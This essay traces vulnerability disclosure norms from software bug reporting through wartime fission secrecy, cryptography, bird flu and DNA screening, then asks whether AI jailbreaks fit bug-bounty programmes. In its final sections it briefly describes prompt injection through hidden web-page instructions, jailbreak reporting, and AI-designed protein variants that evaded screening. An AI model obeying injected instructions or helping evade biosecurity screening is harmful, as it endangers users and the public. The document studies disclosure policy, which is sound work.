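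Neither had strong evidence on that point. *Security woes* (Lemos, 2001) quotes Culp, in an interview about the essay, as saying that the worms had settled the question "conclusively". But patches for those flaws were already out, so the worms show the danger of publishing attack code while users are slow to update, and are little evidence of what happens when a finder publishes before there is a patch. Culp also counted only the flaws that led to worms, leaving out those whose published instructions did no visible harm. Schneier's evidence was that companies had gone from ignoring flaws to fixing them quickly in the eight or so years since full disclosure became common. That is plausible, but the internet became commercial over the same years, which gave companies other reasons to improve.

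Culp insisted that he wanted self-restraint and no new laws, but some researchers still saw a threat. Webster (2001), in *'White Hat' Hackers Threaten Information Anarchy*, reported that a researcher known as HellNbak had called for flooding every maker's security department with new reports, to show companies what they would miss if finders stopped cooperating.

### From "responsible" to "coordinated"

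Microsoft and several security firms formed the Organization for Internet Safety to write common rules. Separately, Christey and Wysopal (2002) submitted a draft, *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, to the body that sets internet standards. Chris Wysopal had been a member of L0pht, the group that mocked Microsoft, and had advised on the first RFPolicy under his hacker name, Weld Pond. By then he worked for @stake, a security company that had absorbed L0pht. The draft never became a standard, but its title helped spread the phrase "responsible disclosure". People who rejected this trend left in July 2002 for a new mailing list called Full Disclosure.

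The word "responsible" prolonged the dispute because it implied that finders who disclosed flaws in other ways were irresponsible. In June 2010 Tavis Ormandy, an engineer at Google, published a flaw in the Windows help system five days after telling Microsoft about it. The next month Microsoft announced that it would say "coordinated" instead. The new word described what the parties did without criticising finders who did something else. Microsoft's position otherwise changed little, as it still believed that details should normally wait for the update.

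### Project Zero's ninety days

In 2014 Google formed Project Zero, a team of well-paid specialists who look for flaws in other companies' products as well as Google's. The team gave every maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, twice CERT/CC's limit, but was much stricter about exceptions. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix. A month later it introduced a 14-day grace period for makers that had nearly finished a fix.

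At first Project Zero could publish as soon as a maker had fixed the flaw. ITPro's *Google's Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures* reports that in 2020 the team began waiting the full 90 days even if the fix came early. This was meant to encourage makers to finish patches sooner, so that users would have time to install them before publication. Willis (2021), writing for Project Zero, reported that makers had not sped up much and still complained that details came out before most users had updated.

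The team therefore separated the two periods in a rule that became known as 90+30. From 2021, a maker had 90 days to produce a fix. If it met that deadline, Project Zero withheld the technical details for 30 days after the fix so that users had time to install it. If the maker missed the deadline, Project Zero published the details at once. For flaws that attackers were already using, the maker had seven days instead of 90.

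Willis called 90+30 a slight step back from rapid publication. He admitted that the extra month would make it harder for defenders to judge the risk, test the patch and write detection rules. But arguments over publishing details had become an obstacle to working with makers, and he hoped to settle them and then shorten both periods. He thought 84 and 28 days likely for 2022, but 90+30 lasted until November 2026. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that AI-assisted search then led the team to adopt a shorter timetable.

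In July 2025, Project Zero announced a trial that changed what the public hears during the embargo (Willis, 2025). It would publicly name the maker, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. Many of the flaws it found were in chips and the software that drives them, and a chipmaker could finish a fix long before the phone companies that used its chips passed it on. With early notice, those companies would know to ask for the fix. Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding flaws, followed the same policy, so an AI system was already working under a timetable designed for people.

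Willis said the notices would not help attackers, because they contained no technical details. By contrast, the RFPolicy of 2000 said that announcing a problem without its details had proved futile, because other researchers were then just as likely to find it and might not follow the same rules. Which view is right depends on how hard it is to find a flaw when you know only which product has it.

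### Whether publication makes makers faster

The case for a deadline assumes that makers respond to publicity. The main test of this assumption comes from economists at Carnegie Mellon, the university that houses CERT/CC. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used records from CERT/CC and from SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, to compare flaws that the public knew about with flaws that only the maker had heard of. It estimated that disclosure made a maker that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment.

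The comparison is difficult because flaws are not made public at random. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blog post that reanalysed the team's data from 2001 to 2003, found that public flaws had stayed unpatched for longer. It suggests that finders tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and makers fix those first. But after adjusting for severity, year and type of maker, the blogger concluded that patches took about 35 per cent longer when the report was private. The gap was about 90 per cent for minor flaws and 13 per cent for serious ones. The model explained little of the variation, and a revised version put the average gap at 63 per cent.

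The blogger's reanalysis can't confirm the original finding. In a model of this type, a positive coefficient normally means that the patch arrives sooner, as it does for severe flaws in the same results. The net coefficient for private reports is also positive. If the post describes its variable correctly, makers fixed privately reported flaws faster, which is the opposite of what the blogger concluded.

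Both studies also measure the effect of publication, but a deadline is supposed to work earlier, through the threat of publication. Project Zero's 2020 trial provides a little evidence about deadlines themselves. Makers who already faced a 90-day limit did not hurry just because finishing early would give their users more time to install the fix.

Publication can also help attackers. In an earlier paper, *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2004) studied both attackers and makers. They found that makers responded quickly to immediate disclosure, but attacks also became more frequent before declining over time. A later study by two security firms, Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, examined 473 flaws that attackers had used. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports that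 attackers gained a critical head start when attack code came out before the patch, and that its early release did not make companies treat the problem as more urgent. Because every flaw in the sample had been attacked, the study cannot show how often the early release of attack code leads to no attacks.

Overall, the research gives some support to setting a date for telling the public that a flaw exists, but less to releasing working attack code on that date. CERT/CC made roughly the same distinction in 2000.

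### Earlier rounds of cheap discovery

Finders in software have had powerful automated tools before, and each time the norm adapted in a different way.

In April 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that checked the computers on a network for well-known flaws and displayed the results in a web browser. An intruder no longer had to know what to look for. The press predicted a wave of break-ins, and Farmer lost his job at Silicon Graphics, but no such wave became apparent. Schneier recalled in 2001 that people had vilified Farmer, and noted that such scanners had since become ordinary products for administrators. Because SATAN looked only for known flaws, it did not make embargoes less useful. It did make the patch gap more dangerous, since an attacker could now quickly find every machine whose owner had not installed a published fix. After SATAN, the industry came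 to accept scanners that detect flaws, while people like Culp and Schneier still objected to tools that exploit them.

Fuzzing is closer to automated red-teaming because it finds flaws that nobody knew about. A fuzzer feeds a program large amounts of random or malformed input and records what makes it crash. In an experiment that anyone could repeat, Barton Miller and his students at the University of Wisconsin showed in 1990 that this crude method could crash between a quarter and a third of the standard Unix programs they tried.

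In 2001 researchers at the University of Oulu in Finland applied a more systematic version of this approach to SNMP, a common language for managing network equipment, and found many flaws at once. Schneier (2002) noted in *Crypto-Gram* that hundreds and possibly thousands of products used the protocol. CERT/CC had to warn many makers, and it published in February 2002, after its usual 45-day deadline. The Oulu group released its test suite at the same time, which let makers check their own products but also let attackers look for ones that still failed.

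The embargo survived fuzzing because the people who could fix the code also had fuzzers, and often had more computing power to run them on. Large makers began to fuzz their own code before release, which removed many of the flaws that an outsider with the same tool would have found. Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which has tested widely used free programs since 2016, keeps each report private for up to 90 days.

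Since 2017, a Google program called syzbot has been fuzzing the Linux kernel around the clock. The kernel is the core of the operating system that runs most servers and Android phones. Syzbot emails its findings to public mailing lists without first giving the kernel's developers time to fix the bugs privately, and many reports include a short program that reproduces the crash. Anyone can run the same fuzzer, whose code is public, so keeping the reports secret would hide little from a capable attacker. There are also thousands of reports, and for most of them nobody has yet worked out how much the crash matters for security. Deciding which ones to keep private would take time that the developers would rather spend fixing bugs.

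The arrangement has drawbacks. Hundreds of reports stay open at any one time, and some crashes that looked harmless have turned out to be useful to attackers. It is hard to say whether users would be better off with private reports, since the kernel never had an embargoed version of syzbot to compare. Still, the kernel is an example of a large project that gave up embargoes for one source of flaws and kept them for others, as researchers who find a serious flaw by hand can still report it privately.

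### What held the bargain together

Nobody could force a finder to wait, so the bargain depended on people expecting to deal with each other again. In 2000 the group was small enough for this to work. The first RFPolicy drew on advice from Elias Levy, who ran Bugtraq, from the editor of a rival list and from Wysopal. A maker that mistreated one finder could expect the others to hear of it. The number of new flaws was also small enough for people to read through them. NewsFactor Network's *Full Disclosure* quotes Hernan's estimate that evaluating a year's 3,000 new flaws at 20 minutes each would take 1,000 hours, or half a year of one person's work.

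Reputation mattered to both finders and makers. Finders wanted credit because it led to jobs. In *Wearing Many Hats*, a history based on dozens of interviews, Goerzen and Coleman argue that negotiating full disclosure was one way hackers of the 1990s became respectable professionals. Makers paid more attention to some senders than to others. Arora and colleagues found that makers were slower to patch flaws that CERT/CC had not published. CERT/CC may have had better contacts, but it may also have handled the more important flaws. In 2007 Steve Christey recommended a US government document on disclosure and deliberately left out both the RFPolicy and his own draft with Wysopal. He explained in *Re: Vendor guidelines regarding security contacts* that a maker was more likely to respond to the Department of Homeland Security than to a pseudonymous author unknown outside the industry.

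Makers also learned that threats could backfire. Culp's warning brought a promise of more bug reports. According to ;login: (2001), the magazine of a computing association, when the music industry threatened to sue researchers in 2001 over a paper on copy protection, the researchers presented it anyway with outside support. Threats did sometimes silence people. That same year Niels Ferguson withheld his findings about a flaw in Intel's video encryption because he feared prosecution, and Schneier pointed out that buyers then had to decide whether to believe Ferguson or Intel. Over time many large makers found it cheaper to thank finders, and later to pay them, than to fight them.

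Under the RFPolicy, a finder could publish the flaw if the maker didn't respond. Makers had no comparable leverage over finders, except the credit they could give or withhold. That credit means little to someone who runs a search program once, wants no recognition and won't deal with the maker again.

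## Telling as few people as possible: physics, cryptography and biology

The disclosure rules that finders and software companies settled on all end in publication, whether after 45 or 90 days. Some physicists, cryptographers and biologists have argued that certain findings should stay private with no release date.

The case for secrecy rests on what readers can do with the knowledge. Someone who reads about a software flaw can install a patch, but no similar fix protects a city from an atomic bomb, and a vaccine against a new influenza virus takes months to make and longer to distribute. When the harm is great and the repair slow or impossible, publication gives attackers a method and defenders little they can use. A laboratory can also release a withheld result later if secrecy proves to be a mistake, but it cannot take back a published one.

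*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, turns this reasoning into a list of factors to check: whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, whether they can apply it, how many people would work on a defence, whether a defence exists, and how hard that defence is to spread. These factors favour publishing unusually strongly in software, so the paper warns AI researchers against simply copying that field's habit of publishing.

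Secrecy only works if everyone able to make the discovery keeps quiet. Suppose that each group with the necessary skill has a 90 per cent chance of staying silent, independently of the others. The chance that all of them stay silent is 81 per cent with two groups, but only about 35 per cent with ten. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) call a related problem the unilateralist's curse. If any one of several people can publish alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone, even when the rest think publishing is a mistake. And even if nobody publishes, an attacker who makes the discovery privately can still use it.

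### Fission in 1939

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and later assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In January 1939, he learned that chemists in Berlin had split the uranium nucleus. If each split released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split more nuclei, and the reaction might grow into an explosion.

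On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose Paris laboratory was likely to look for the extra neutrons. He warned of bombs that would be "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments". He said physicists in America were discussing whether to stop publishing on the subject, and promised to cable if they agreed on anything.

Joliot did not answer. In early March he, Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski found that fission does release neutrons, and *Nature* printed their result on 18 March. Two groups at Columbia University, one around Szilard and the other around Enrico Fermi, found the same thing that month. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* and asked the journal to delay publishing them. Fermi disliked the idea but went along with it.

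Szilard's friends then proposed a plan meant to let authors keep credit for their work. Physicists would submit papers as usual, and journals would record the date but delay printing. Victor Weisskopf cabled the plan to Paris at the end of March, and physicists in Britain were willing to join. Joliot's team replied that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", because an American news service had already told the press about related work in Washington. Joliot also believed in the free exchange of results between countries, and his team was competing with the Americans to be first.

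The Columbia groups saw little point in being the only ones to withhold their results, and published their papers in April. On 22 April the Paris team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, enough for a chain reaction. Within days, physicists in Göttingen and Hamburg had written to ministries in Berlin about uranium.

Joliot's silence would probably not have kept the secret for long, even though his refusal to stay silent looks disastrous in that light. Georgy Flerov and Lev Rusinov counted the neutrons in Leningrad that spring, so at least four teams in three countries had the result within weeks of each other. The Germans had discovered fission and could have made the measurement too.

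### The papers that went missing

A year later, physicists did comply with a voluntary review. In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a paper from Berkeley on a new element made from uranium, and British scientists protested that it might help Germany. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin who had already been pressing for controls, organised the review under the National Research Council. Journal editors sent him papers on uranium, and the reviewers asked authors to delay publishing the sensitive ones. As in Szilard's plan, authors kept their submission dates and could publish after the war.

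By then the war had reduced the number of people who had to agree to secrecy. France had fallen, Halban and Kowarski had escaped to England, and the British were already keeping their own work secret. Most of those who might have published in an American journal now wanted the same side to win.

The review kept papers out of print, but others could still have the same ideas. Louis Turner of Princeton withheld a paper on how a reactor might produce a new explosive element, and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker reached much the same idea in Berlin that July. Secrecy may have done more good with graphite. Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists got discouraging results from their own graphite, and their programme came to depend on scarce heavy water. Historians disagree about how much withholding the result mattered, since some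 Germans suspected that impurities had spoiled their measurement.

Flerov could tell from the gap in the journals that somebody thought fission worth hiding, though not what they had found. In early 1942, by then a lieutenant in the Soviet air force, he went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded to his latest work. He found no papers on fission, and the field's best-known physicists had stopped publishing. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Stalin's government had also been getting reports on the British project from its spies since 1941.

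### Cryptographers and the NSA

Until the 1970s, governments did most serious work in cryptography, the mathematics of codes. In the United States that meant the National Security Agency (NSA), which could classify whatever its staff discovered. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised RSA, a practical version. The NSA feared that foreign governments would adopt ciphers it could not read, or learn from academic papers how it broke the ones they already used.

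In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was sponsoring a symposium that October, to warn that publishing or presenting papers on cryptography might break arms export laws. Meyer had signed as an ordinary member, but reporters found that he worked for the NSA. The agency said he had acted on his own. Hellman took the advice of Stanford's lawyers and presented his two students' papers himself, since the university could defend a professor more easily. MIT stopped mailing copies of the RSA report to people who had asked for it, then resumed a few months later, and the government prosecuted nobody.

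Bobby Ray Inman, who became the NSA's director that same month, eventually tried negotiation. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended a voluntary review. Authors would send their papers to the NSA before publication, the agency would reply promptly, and a committee would advise on disputes, but they could publish whatever the outcome. George Davida, a computer scientist and the only member to dissent, argued that review would discourage people from working in the field and that the NSA had not shown it was necessary. The government had put a secrecy order on his own patent application in 1978, then withdrawn the order after protests.

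Some authors submitted papers to the NSA, which seldom objected. The review faded over the following decade, mainly because it covered too few of the people who could make the discoveries. Americans could ignore it, and cryptographers in Europe, Israel and Japan had no reason to take part. Banks and software companies also wanted ciphers that outsiders had tried to break. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of Hellman's two students from 1977. Somebody gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, who posted it on the internet.

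Smaller groups kept secrets much longer. Clifford Cocks, at Britain's code-breaking agency GCHQ, invented the equivalent of RSA in 1973. Britain did not admit it until 1997, but its secrecy kept the idea from the public for only four years. IBM kept a powerful method of attacking ciphers from the public for longer. Its researchers found the method in about 1974 and said nothing at the NSA's request, and outsiders did not publish it until 1990. IBM had designed the American government's standard cipher to resist the method, so users of that cipher were protected from it without knowing why, but people who relied on other ciphers got neither a repair nor a warning.

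### Bird flu

In 2011 two teams showed that they could alter H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely passed from one person to another. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin submitted its paper to *Nature*.

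That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee that advises the US government, recommended that the journals print the general conclusions and leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. It had never asked for such an omission before. Its members judged that a pandemic could be catastrophic and that few readers needed the method to prepare for one.

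The plan needed a way to give the full papers to the few people who needed them, such as laboratories in Asia and Egypt that watched wild viruses for the same changes. Officials could not quickly find a lawful way to do it. American export rules restricted whom they could send the details to, and freedom-of-information law might have forced them to release the text. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication after a delay. By then, copies had also reached reviewers and colleagues, and Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta.

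At the end of March the board reviewed revised versions and changed its advice. It backed publishing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by twelve votes to six. The new versions made it clearer that Fouchier's ferrets had not died after catching the virus through the air, and members heard more about the value of the data for surveillance. Michael Osterholm, who voted against, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce that result. Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government, which he applied for under protest. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

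A separate restriction on the research itself lasted longer. In January 2012, 39 influenza scientists, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on this kind of experiment. They extended it to a year while governments wrote new rules. Few laboratories could do the work, and most of their leaders had signed. The laboratories all depended on public money that the dispute put at risk.

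### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether an order is dangerous, largely by comparing it with known harmful sequences. In 2023 Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz at Microsoft began to test whether AI could get around this check. With partners that included DNA companies and makers of screening software, they used public AI tools to design variants of known harmful proteins. The screening programs could not reliably recognise these variants. The team worked only on computers and made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would do harm.

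The researchers treated the result as a security team would treat a newly found software flaw. They told government officials and the companies that screen orders, kept the details confidential for months, and helped write and distribute a fix. Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues then published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* in *Science* in October 2025. After the fix, the screening programs caught on average about 97 per cent of the variants that the researchers rated most likely to work. A better design tool might increase the share that gets through.

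The sensitive data and code are not public. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit in Geneva, holds them in tiers by how dangerous they are. Applicants state who they are and what they want the material for, and experts decide on each request. The agreement also allows the non-profit to release material that is no longer dangerous. *Science* accepted this arrangement in place of the open data it normally requires.

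Officials in the bird flu dispute had no such route. The Microsoft team also had an easier problem, because the few people who could repair the flaw knew one another and were willing to act. The team needed to keep the flaw secret only until it was repaired. Secrecy still left a risk, because anyone could download the design tools and might have found the same flaw during those months.

### Weaknesses in working cryptography

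AI has since revived the 1977 argument among cryptographers. In July 2026 Anthropic openly published two attacks found with its Claude Mythos Preview model. Neither affected any system in use, according to its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). In November it privately showed several cryptographers another result, about the mathematics behind some post-quantum cryptography, the newer codes meant to resist quantum computers. Anthropic published that result on 30 November, and an independent group of cryptographers reported the same day that it did not break any deployed standard in practice.

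Anthropic and OpenAI handled another set of discoveries very differently. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that each company's researchers had independently discovered weaknesses in codes that internet security relies on, while testing models not yet released. Both companies described the problems as mathematical, unrelated to the November papers and no immediate threat to the public. The main post-quantum standards are unaffected.

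OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about their discoveries first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and neither they nor the government has named the affected algorithms. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, adds that nobody has said whether the discoveries weaken the assumptions behind those algorithms or break them.

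Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms currently in use. According to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), the centre had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. He would not say whether an attack needed a quantum computer.

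The NSA had announced the day before that AI companies had come forward to "responsibly disclose" discoveries. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Hale, 2026) repeats the phrase. This older software term fits badly here because a mathematical weakness has no single maker to receive the report, and nobody has promised to publish the details by any date. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting American ones, so the companies reported the weaknesses to an agency that might want to use them.

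The argument for restriction is still fairly strong. The post-quantum standards are ready, but installing them everywhere takes years. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030, while Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027. A new standard also can't protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded. And unlike the people who bought Chubb's locks, users can take the main precaution without knowing the method.

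Two companies found weaknesses separately, and they have not said whether these were the same. If they were, two companies found the same secret within months, and a third finder seems likely. If they were different, each may have only one finder so far, but there was more than one weakness to find, and at least two laboratories have models that can find them. Either way, secrecy depends on every laboratory that has a comparable model. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Google had made similar progress to a lesser extent. The companies are also withholding the discovery dates, so outsiders cannot work out how quickly the second find followed the first.

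The government has also tried to restrict the research itself. VandeHei reports that it asked the laboratories to pause their work, partly because it feared China would steal it, and that it was unclear whether all of them did. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two unnamed people who said that all three companies had paused. They also said the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive work and a right to see important findings first. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said that the government is right to make such decisions about code-breaking.

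Many cryptographers accept the secrecy but not the pause. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports holding back discoveries that threaten systems in use while people work on a remedy, but opposes slowing the research, because adversaries can make the same discoveries. Shafi Goldwasser helped to found modern cryptography, and also a company that sells encryption products. Matt Blaze, who published the master-key method in 2003, took a similar view when the November papers appeared. "We can't declare a moratorium on breaking ciphers", Blaze (2026) wrote. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Those estimates are of general ability, and a Chinese laboratory might need longer to look in the right place.

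Outsiders noticed the silence, as Flerov had. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Zvi (2026) recounts the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's earlier prediction that AI companies were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells". Many readers assumed Aaronson had inside knowledge, and rumours spread that AI had cracked the codes protecting banks. Johnson blames the lack of detail for much of the alarm. Knodel (2026) writes in *How to Respond Not if but When* that people should have waited for the experts. But she concedes that even the launch of the cryptographers' review group fed the rumours, because readers took it as a sign of catastrophe.

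### When silence holds

| Case | Who could find it | Who agreed to keep quiet | When the silence was to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission neutrons, 1939 | At least four teams in three countries | Columbia, but not Paris | No date |
| Uranium papers, from 1940 | Physicists on both sides of the war | Authors writing for American journals | After the war |
| Academic cryptography, from 1981 | A growing international field | Some American authors | No date |
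| H5N1 papers, 2011–12 | Two teams, with others able to follow | Neither team for long | No date |
| DNA screening, 2023–25 | Anyone with the public design tools | The finders and the screening companies | After the repair, with some data still restricted |
| Cryptography in use, 2026 | At least two AI companies | Those two and the US government | No public date |

The number of finders matters less than how many of them are outside the agreement. Only a few teams could have measured the neutrons in 1939, but one refusal ended the plan. Many physicists worked on uranium in 1940, but those who might have published in American journals had a common enemy. Restriction also lasted longer where finders lost little by keeping quiet. Breit's reviewers protected authors' credit for being first, and the Microsoft team got its paper in *Science*, whereas the redaction plan asked Fouchier and Kawaoka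 to give up the full publication scientists normally expect.

An agreed end to the secrecy also helps. The Microsoft team and the screening companies were working towards a repair, which gave them reason to keep quiet and to hurry. Without a deadline, the people responsible can put off a repair, as software makers did before CERT/CC set its 45-day limit. In the 2026 case, government warnings and the companies' own timetable create some pressure to finish, but nobody has committed to telling the public later which algorithms were weak.

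Most jailbreaks would be hard to restrict in this way. An AI company can bind its paid testers with confidentiality agreements, and a government can intervene over a particular jailbreak, but neither can silence a stranger who runs a program at home to search for jailbreaks. The harmful knowledge that a jailbreak might release is sometimes better suited to secrecy. If only a few laboratories know how to make a dangerous virus, someone who discovers that a model gives out the method can report this, and how often it happens, without repeating what the model wrote.

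## The view that jailbreaks are not vulnerabilities

Several large AI companies invite reports of security flaws but not of jailbreaks. They reject the assumption, shared by all sides of the debate over open publication, deadlines and secrecy, that a jailbreak is the kind of flaw the disclosure norm covers. If the companies are right, automated search can't make the norm obsolete for jailbreaks, because the norm never applied to them.

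### The case for leaving them out

Computer security mostly protects people from one another. An attacker who used Heartbleed could read a stranger's password, whereas someone who jailbreaks a chatbot gets text back in their own account, and no other customer loses anything. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered the company's AI products until October 2025, excluded jailbreaks, describing them as content generated "in your own session". 0DIN's *Program Scope*, the rules of a bounty programme for AI models and apps, separates attacks that read or change data without permission from those that affect only a model's output. 0DIN does buy jailbreaks, but it pays $500 to $1,000 for them, compared with $15,000 for extracting a model's weights.

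A jailbreak also has no discrete fix, so there would be no patch to wait for during an embargo. OpenAI's policy describes problems with its models as "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

The text that a jailbreak produces may be available elsewhere. Google (2023) excluded harmful answers that people could already find online, and OpenAI (2026) excludes jailbreaks that produce rude language or facts that are easy to find with a search engine.

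Finally, what a model should refuse to say is a product decision, and companies make different ones. Piao and colleagues point out that nobody expects a spell-checker to refuse to correct abusive letters. It isn't a security engineer's job to set editorial policy, but an engineer who receives a report of a chatbot's cruel joke has to rule on it.

These arguments work well for the cruel joke but badly for help with a weapon, which would hurt people outside the session. CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability also requires only that someone can violate a security policy. Ordinary access rules are policy choices too. A company decides which employees may open the payroll file, and a way around that decision is still a security flaw.

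Model flaws are also hard to sort by whether they let one user harm another. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something that another person's AI agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent follows them. Google and OpenAI accept reports of injections that harm the agent's owner. Jailbreaks and injections both work because a model follows text that it should have ignored, so the same weakness may count as a vulnerability in an agent but not in a chatbot.

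Whether an answer is available elsewhere must be judged case by case, and the result changes as models improve. Google's rules gave the example of using a model to find flaws in open-source software, which public tools could already do. By October 2025, Google had announced in *How we’re securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) that its AI had found previously unknown flaws in well-tested, widely used programs.

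### What makers' policies cover

In a study that appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, Piao and colleagues examined the policies of 264 AI makers. They took the companies from product lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm, so the sample ranges from model developers to sellers of data-analysis tools. They found no channel for reporting any kind of flaw at 96 companies (36 per cent). They collected 168 policies from the rest, some little more than an email address.

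The team divided each policy into standard parts, such as scope, rewards and safe harbour. Only 48 makers mentioned AI flaws, and the team sorted 422 passages from their policies by theme. To check the method, two researchers labelled the same 100 passages separately. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The study then counted how often policies accepted or excluded each kind of flaw:

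| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreak | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (confident false statements) | 1 | 6 |

About 1 per cent of the makers therefore accepted jailbreaks and 3 per cent excluded them. The other 253 had no written position. A maker without one may still fix a flaw. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has fixed a prompt injection although its policy does not mention AI flaws. But a finder can't tell in advance how such a maker will respond. Makers were most willing to accept a flaw when their policies described it by the security rule it broke, so a finder may do better to report the consequence and avoid the word "jailbreak".

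Eight makers said they excluded AI flaws because the reports showed too little impact, seven because the model was behaving as expected, and five because the result was hard to reproduce. Only two said they could not patch the problem, although that reason is the most relevant to an embargo.

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents from a public database of AI failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 per cent of the incidents, but only 5 per cent of makers accepted reports of such problems. Academic security research had a similar emphasis to the policies, with over half of the papers compared concerning technical attacks on models. The database relies on press reports and public submissions, so it probably overrepresents offensive chatbots and underrepresents intrusions that attract little notice. Many of the incidents also involved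 no attacker, so while they show that makers' programmes miss much of the harm people complain about, they don't show that jailbreaks cause it.

The policies were still changing when the study ended in 2025. In 2016, researchers published the first attack that copied a model through its public interface. Google and Microsoft were the first makers to explicitly accept reports of such attacks, in 2023. Nubank, a Brazilian bank, described reports about its language-model products as "temporarily out of scope". Some exclusions may reflect how far a security team's work has progressed more than what its members consider a vulnerability.

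### Google, Meta and the former xAI

The Edinburgh study takes its title from Google's rules, which distinguish security vulnerabilities, where a loophole needs a fix, from abuse risks, which are "often inherent to product features". Piao and colleagues treat the phrase as a reason for leaving harmful content out, but in the rules it introduces a programme that paid up to $13,337 for abuse risks. Google was therefore already paying for flaws that had no discrete fix, such as a technique for posting enough fake reviews on Google Maps to shift a rating without detection. Because it could not realistically remove reviews, it wanted protections against large-scale abuse.

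In October 2025 Google moved AI reports to a new programme that pays up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data. Jailbreaks remained ineligible. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes the company as saying that a reward programme is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Google still wants users to report jailbreaks through the feedback buttons in its products. Kotsovinos and Flynn explain that the buttons record details, such as the model version and the user's context, that Google's safety staff need to diagnose the behaviour and then carry out "long-term, model-wide safety training".

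Feedback buttons are a sensible way to collect thousands of bad answers, but a poor way to report a method that works across many subjects. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say that when they tried the buttons, they could mark a response as unsafe but had nowhere to explain the technique, got no acknowledgement and could not follow what happened next. Both stand to benefit from better channels, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers.

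Meta says less about its reasons. Its *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025) welcomed reports of "integral privacy or security issues" in its language models, such as ways to extract their training data. Meta's scope page had the same wording in April 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave list Meta among the companies that explicitly exclude jailbreaks, but the page never mentions them, and the exclusion follows from what Meta counts as a security issue.

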